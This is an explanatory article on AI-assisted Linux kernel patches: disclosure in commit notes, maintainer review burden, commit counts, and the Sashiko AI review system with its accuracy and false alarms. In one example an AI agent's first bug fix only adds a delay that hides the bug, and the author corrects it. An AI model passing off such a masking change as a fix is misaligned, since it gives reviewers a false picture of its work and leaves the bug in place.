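Ana's fix for the exnet driver needs two additions. An agent found the bug, so the commit message should say so. The agent also wrote the fix, and Ana should explain that to the reviewer. A single patch usually has no cover letter, so she can put the explanation in the notes below the three hyphens, as Layton suggested in July:

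```
net: exnet: wait for the stats job before freeing its memory

(The explanation and the test results, as before)

ExampleAI, an AI agent, found this bug.

Fixes: 8b41d07ce25a ("net: exnet: read error counters in background")
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
---
I asked ExampleAI to look for memory errors in the driver. It also
wrote the test script, the fix and a first draft of the commit message.
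Its first fix only added a delay, which hid the bug, so I told it to
wait for the job instead. I read the KASAN report myself and checked
that exnet_remove() holds no lock that the job needs.
```

Git removes the notes, so the permanent history shows that an AI agent found the bug, but not that it wrote the fix. That is enough for the maintainers who met in Prague. A contributor who wants to follow the written guidelines exactly can change the sentence in the commit message to "ExampleAI found this bug and wrote the fix".

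The notes are more useful to a reviewer than "Assisted-by: LLM" would have been. Ben, who maintains the driver, learns that the first fix was wrong and why, so he can check whether the second one has a similar problem. He also learns which checks Ana made herself and can ask her about them.

In a series, the cover letter can show which patches need the closest look. Suppose Ana adds a function that resets the network card after an error, and an agent writes the tests:

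```
Patch 1 adds the reset function. I wrote it without AI.

Patch 2 adds tests for it. ExampleAI wrote them from my list of error
cases. I checked that each test fails if I take out the code it tests.
```

If Ana follows the written guidelines, she should also mention the tool in the second patch's commit message. She can leave the first patch's message as it is, even if she used an AI tool to correct the spelling.

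## Reviewing AI-assisted patches

Ana's notes give Ben, who maintains her driver, a good start on his review. He also receives many patches without such notes, from people he has never heard of. Under the kernel's rules, he can decide how to treat these patches, but the rules don't reduce the number he receives.

### What a maintainer may do

Under the kernel's generated-content document, a maintainer can question the author of a patch, ask for extra tests, or give the patch lower priority than work that people wrote themselves. The maintainer can also refuse the patch, and doesn't have to review it in detail first if the author can't explain it. Maintainers have had these powers in writing since April 2026, and the changes to the Assisted-by tag did not affect those powers.

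Asking a question usually takes Ben the least effort. Suppose he asks whether the new call in `exnet_remove()` could wait forever. Ana has checked the locks, so she can answer in two lines. Someone who had forwarded the same patch unread would have to study the driver first or send whatever an LLM produced. Asking questions only works if Ben knows the driver well enough to recognise an invented answer.

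The maintainers of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, are blunt about which patches they will refuse. On 2 July 2026, Starovoitov (2026), in *[ANN] Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, complained about people who let an AI find a bug and write a fix, then send it "without much thinking". He said three out of four such patches were wrong. The maintainers would ignore any fix without a reproducer, and he took a missing one as a sign that the AI had been unable to write it. They would also decline to fix race conditions that a tester can trigger only by adding a delay to the kernel. He compared the chances of hitting such a bug to those of cosmic rays crashing the hardware.

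He gave no count to support the three-in-four figure. It can only cover patches that he recognised as AI-generated, and good ones are probably harder to recognise. His rule about delays is also stricter than the coding-assistants document. Ana's reproducer relied on such a delay, although her bug can occur without one. If her driver had come under BPF's rules, Starovoitov might have refused a correct patch. The policy allows this because it lets each maintainer decide what evidence is enough.

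The policy doesn't give maintainers a way to detect AI use. It doesn't limit how many patches a person may send, and it can't add reviewers. Suppose a maintainer can review 20 patches a week and 30 arrive each week. After ten weeks, 100 are waiting. Refusing patches shortens the queue only if it takes less time than reviewing them.

BPF has a partial remedy. Starovoitov's notice repeated a rule that developers who have sent ten or more patches must review other people's, and should thoroughly review a comparable patch for each of their own that they want merged. The number of reviews then grows with the number of patches. But people who forward AI-generated patches without reading them could do the same with AI-generated reviews.

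### Signs of a careless patch

Since maintainers can't detect AI use reliably, they look for signs that nobody checked the work. The first three signs below come from Starovoitov's notice, and the others are problems that reviewers have long had with careless patches:

| Sign | Why it worries a reviewer | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A bug fix has no reproducer | The bug may not exist | The bug needs hardware the author doesn't have |
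| The reproducer needs an added delay | The bug may almost never occur in practice | The delay makes a real bug quicker to test |
| A newcomer sends fixes to several subsystems at once | The sender may not understand any of them | The same mistake occurs in many drivers |
| The description doesn't match the code | Nobody may have compared the two | The author revised the code and forgot the message |
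| The sender doesn't answer questions | The sender may be unable to defend the patch | The sender is busy or discouraged |

Reviewers also consider who sent the patch. According to LWN's summary of *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets*, LLM-assisted patches tend to come from people the community doesn't know. The two large sets in the title came from respected developers, and reviewers received them rather differently. Relying on the sender's reputation is a sensible shortcut because an established developer is likely to stay and fix the code, but it puts a newcomer's careful patch at a disadvantage.

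Even a reviewer with good judgement will sometimes wrongly accuse a contributor of submitting slop. In a hypothetical set of 100 patches, 20 are slop, and the reviewer flags 90% of those along with 5% of the honest ones. That makes 18 correct accusations and 4 false ones, so about 18% of the accusations are false. A newcomer who has spent a week on a patch may not come back after being falsely accused, and contributors who see it happen have a reason to hide their own use of AI.

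Ben can avoid most of this by leaving AI out of the conversation. If a patch has no reproducer, he can ask for one. If the description is wrong, he can point to the line that contradicts it. Either way, he gets the information he needs without having to prove how the sender made the patch.

### What the commit counts show

Someone has to accept each commit that goes into the Linux kernel. Phoronix, a Linux news site, counted 12,468 commits in the merge window for Linux 7.0 and 19,671 in the one for 7.4, an increase of about 58%.

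AI is probably part of the reason for the surge in patches. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes The Register, which links the surge to Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding bugs. Other software shows the same pattern. Microsoft, for example, fixed a record 974 flaws in September.

But the number of commits doesn't measure AI use. It rises when a person fixes a bug that an AI found, even if the fix contains no AI-written code, and when a developer splits one large change into ten small ones. More companies may also have been contributing, or a large project may have been ready for only one of the two releases. The Assisted-by tag doesn't show how much AI was used either, since only about 10% of commits in the 7.3 cycle had it and the true share of AI-assisted commits was surely higher.

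Torvalds has been unsure whether AI explains the size of recent release candidates. When the second candidate for 7.3 was unusually large, he wrote that everyone would blame AI, "whether that's really the cause or not". Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, counted 615 commits from 292 people in that candidate. A week earlier, Torvalds had attributed the size of the first candidate to a long list of hardware registers for AMD graphics chips, which is unrelated to LLM use.

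Commit counts also miss much of the review work because they include only patches that a maintainer accepted. A series that a reviewer spends three hours reading and then rejects doesn't appear in them. If Starovoitov is right that three in four AI fixes are bad, commit counts could leave out most of the AI fixes that reviewers deal with.

### Stoakes withdraws from general review

In November 2026, Stoakes stopped reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. He blamed "the current throughput in the kernel resulting from AI-generated series" in a message quoted in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*. He apologised and said he wanted to make his inbox a little more manageable. He had split the change into separate patches for general memory management and for the memory-management code written in Rust, a programming language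 the kernel uses alongside C, so that the maintainers of each area could take their own.

Stoakes kept the areas he maintains, although the headline suggests he resigned. The loss of a reviewer is still serious for memory management. Patches there used to go in unless a reviewer objected, as Stoakes had warned in January, so each reviewer who leaves makes it more likely that nobody reads a patch.

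He told The Register that he used to see AI-generated work about once a week, then every day, and that it now makes up half of his reviews. In Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, he puts it at "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". He also said that AI slop already wasted too much time and that this was only the start.

The estimate of half is one reviewer's impression, and he has no better way to detect AI than anyone else. He is also a long-standing critic of how the project handles AI. His figure covers patches sent to him, which may be very different from what the kernel accepts. But he has read a great many of these patches, and his decision to give up reviewing, which he says was only partly because of AI, is better evidence of the burden than any percentage.

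### Are the fixes catching up?

Torvalds was more hopeful the same week. In his announcement of the second release candidate for 7.4, he attributed its size to "various AI fixes" and to code he had been too busy to include in the first. Starovoitov had told him that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which Torvalds wrote "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point.

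Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF had seen "more AI-written fixes than bug reports". That goes further than Torvalds did. He was passing on a colleague's claim, which compared the speed of fixes with the speed of new reports and didn't mention who had written the fixes.

If the claim is right, developers are fixing more BPF bugs than people report, so the backlog is shrinking. They may have become faster at fixing bugs, but people may also be sending fewer reports. Starovoitov announced in July that his team would ignore weak reports, which could have discouraged some senders.

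His claim is compatible with Stoakes's. Old code contains a limited number of bugs, so a flood of reports about it should end once AI tools have found most of them and developers have fixed them. People can generate clean-ups and new features without any similar limit, so memory management could stay overloaded long after BPF has caught up.

### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in a November blog post, *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. Gushchin, who works at Google, had announced Sashiko in March as a way to relieve reviewers.

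Sashiko collects patches from the public mailing lists and sends them to an LLM with related code and history. It has general instructions for the LLM and special ones for different parts of the kernel, which build on a set by the developer Chris Mason. According to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the documentation for the August version, each review goes through 11 stages:

1. Look for flaws in the purpose and design of the change.
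2. Check whether the code does what the commit message claims.
3. Follow the code step by step, looking for logic errors.
4. Look for misuse of memory and other resources.
5. Look for errors in locking and timing.
6. Look for security holes.
7. Check how drivers use the hardware.
8. Combine duplicate findings.
9. Compare the remaining concerns with arguments for dismissing them, and keep those that the code supports.
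10. Verify the findings again and estimate their severity.
11. Write an email with comments on the relevant lines.

Suppose Ana had posted her agent's first fix, which only made the cleanup wait for a tenth of a second. In the fourth stage, Sashiko should detect that the job could still be running when the driver frees its memory. If she posted the corrected fix, the fifth stage should check whether the cleanup holds a lock that the job needs. Using several narrow passes makes the LLM less likely to overlook other problems because of an obvious one. But Sashiko may still find a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

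### Does it find half of all bugs?

According to Sashiko's documentation, its developers tested it on the bugs fixed by the last 1,000 mainline commits with a Fixes tag, without filtering the commits. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs.

In the March announcement, which Stoakes quoted in his reply, Gushchin put the figure at 53%, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He attributed the rise to better models and instructions. He thought no reviewer could reach 100%, because some of the bugs, such as certain build failures and performance problems, are almost impossible to spot by reading code.

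Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, so a system that catches half of them adds a lot to human review. Using recent commits lowers the risk that the fixes were in the model's training data.

However, the documentation also calls Sashiko "in some sense" better than humans because people had missed all 1,000 bugs. The test can't support that claim because it included only bugs that human reviewers missed. A bug caught in review never reaches mainline, so it never gets a Fixes tag. If patches contained 100 bugs and people caught 70, the test would use only the other 30, and Sashiko would find about 16 of them. The test wouldn't show how many of the 70 Sashiko would find. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

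The people who ran the test also knew what each bug was, while a maintainer has to work out which of several comments is right without that knowledge.

### False alarms

According to its documentation, Sashiko's false alarm rate is "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and most of the false alarms are debatable. In March, Stoakes wrote that Sashiko had got quite a bit wrong and produced much more noise than Claude did with Mason's instructions. But it had also found bugs in his patches that he planned to fix, and he expected it to improve quickly.

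The disagreement sharpened when Morton proposed requiring developers to respond to Sashiko's comments on their memory-management patches. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Stoakes and other maintainers objected. Morton said that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews found actual bugs. Stoakes replied that the rate per comment, rather than per review, was worse.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft developer, analysed 204 reviews of memory-management patches and extracted 466 findings, about 2.3 per review. At that rate, 100 reviews would contain about 230 findings. If 60 of those reviews each had one correct finding and the rest had none, only 26% of all findings would be correct. If every finding in those 60 reviews were correct, the share would be 60%. Both figures are well below the 80% implied by the documentation's estimate, although Sashiko may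 have improved between March and August.

The same analysis didn't check whether the comments were correct. In 19% of the reviews, Sashiko reported bugs that had been in the code before the patch, and these took up more than a quarter of the text on average. This can also irritate authors, since someone who changes one line can receive a report about somebody else's mistake and may feel obliged to fix it. The analysis found almost no duplicates. In April, Gushchin said he was working on a way to keep old bugs out of patch reviews and store them in a database for maintainers.

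Gushchin can also make Sashiko more cautious, but then it misses more real bugs. In his answer to Stoakes, he considered sending patch authors all comments and copying in maintainers only on serious ones, such as those about memory corruption. He promised not to email public reviews unless the maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel agreed.

### Several models on one patch

The networking developers run their own copy of Sashiko. In April, Kharat (2026) asked in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?* how contributors could get the same review before posting. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, replied that Google's Sashiko ran on Gemini and networking's on Claude, and that "they find different things". He said he would ideally use all three major models and combine the results, but that this was too expensive.

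In a notice on 18 August, Kicinski wrote that the networking maintainers were "completely overwhelmed", but that Meta had provided the budget and access to run several leading models on each patch. He said that using several models removed some hallucinations, meaning problems that a model had made up. Posch described the models as Meta's own LLMs, but Kicinski did not say whose they were.

Two models rarely report the same false bug, so agreement between them is good evidence that a bug is real. But a maintainer who trusts only agreement will miss many real bugs. If each model finds 54% of bugs and their misses are unrelated, together they would find 79%, but they would agree on only 29%. Reading every comment catches more bugs but also means more false alarms. In practice, the models probably miss some of the same difficult bugs, so their combined total would be lower than 79%.

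Someone also has to check the models' findings. In an April message in *net/mlx5e*, Kicinski (2026) thanked a developer for "reviewing the review" because this checking takes so much of the maintainers' time.

Kicinski also planned to let LLMs do more routine work, such as tracking patches, dealing with common process complaints and editing commit messages. LLMs might eventually apply patches that trusted people had already reviewed. One critic on social media saw a danger like the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, when someone spent years earning the trust of a small project and then hid malicious code in its releases. If an LLM applied a patch because a trusted person had approved it, an attacker would need to win over only that person. The AI policy limits this automation, because whoever passes a patch on must sign off on it and an AI tool is not allowed to sign off.

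Google pays for the public Sashiko service, including the models, although the Linux Foundation owns the code. The kernel's AI reviewers therefore depend on Google and Meta, which also sell or promote AI. Another critic compared Meta's support to a protection racket, since AI had caused much of the overload. The comparison is unfair to Kicinski, who had too many patches to review regardless of the cause, but networking would have a problem if Meta's money stopped.

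### The July dispute over Sashiko

In July 2026, developers on the kernel's media mailing list discussed connecting Sashiko to Patchwork, which they use to track patches. Pinchart asked that a person check Sashiko's comments before they reached patch authors. According to the Russian site Linux.org.ru, he argued that maintainers who want AI reviews should first confirm which problems are real, so that authors don't have to sort through false alarms. He cited recommendations on generative AI from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software.

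Gushchin replied that checking every message by hand would defeat the purpose of helping overloaded maintainers. He also thought the Conservancy's recommendations were negative about AI in general.

Torvalds then wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). He said anyone who disagreed could fork the project (start a separate version from the same code) or walk away. He called AI a tool, and "clearly a useful one".

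This answered people who want AI out of the kernel, but Pinchart had asked who should deal with Sashiko's mistakes. His question was reasonable, because a maintainer may see in a minute that a comment is wrong, while a newcomer could spend a day on it or change correct code because of it. The kernel already applies a similar principle to contributors' assistants, which may not send bug reports themselves.

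Gushchin's objection is strong too. If Ben has to check every Sashiko comment before Ana sees it, he has extra work on each patch. Ana knows her own change and can often judge the comments about it. It would be a reasonable compromise to send her only the severe findings, or to make clear that she can dismiss a comment with a short explanation. Neither would require a maintainer to approve each email.

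### Newcomers without a budget

Torvalds told the Prague summit that he expects serious developers to have enough resources for capable models. Mark Bloch, who works on a network driver, said in April that three internal AI tools reviewed each of his company's commits. His colleagues can therefore fix mistakes in private that a student with a free account may learn about from a public email.

The public Sashiko service reduces this gap. SeongJae Park, another kernel developer, called it the first free web service of its kind that he knew of. But many contributors get the free review only after they have posted the patch, when a bad first version may already have used up a reviewer's patience.

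Kicinski recommended that people without access to Sashiko give Mason's instructions directly to an LLM. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally* explains how to do this with any LLM the contributor prefers. Kicinski said Sashiko seemed to produce better results for people who could get paid access to a model.

Torvalds's wish to stop teaching newcomers makes some sense when reviewers are this busy, because time spent teaching someone who never returns is wasted. But Stoakes's withdrawal leaves memory management short of a reviewer, and a replacement needs years of experience with the code. If maintainers take on only people who already have that experience or an employer's budget, they will have fewer candidates.

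Lunn reminded Kharat that although AI reviews were the big news, the networking developers also run ordinary automated tests on every patch. These tests are among the most useful checks, and contributors can run them for free on their own machines before sending a patch.
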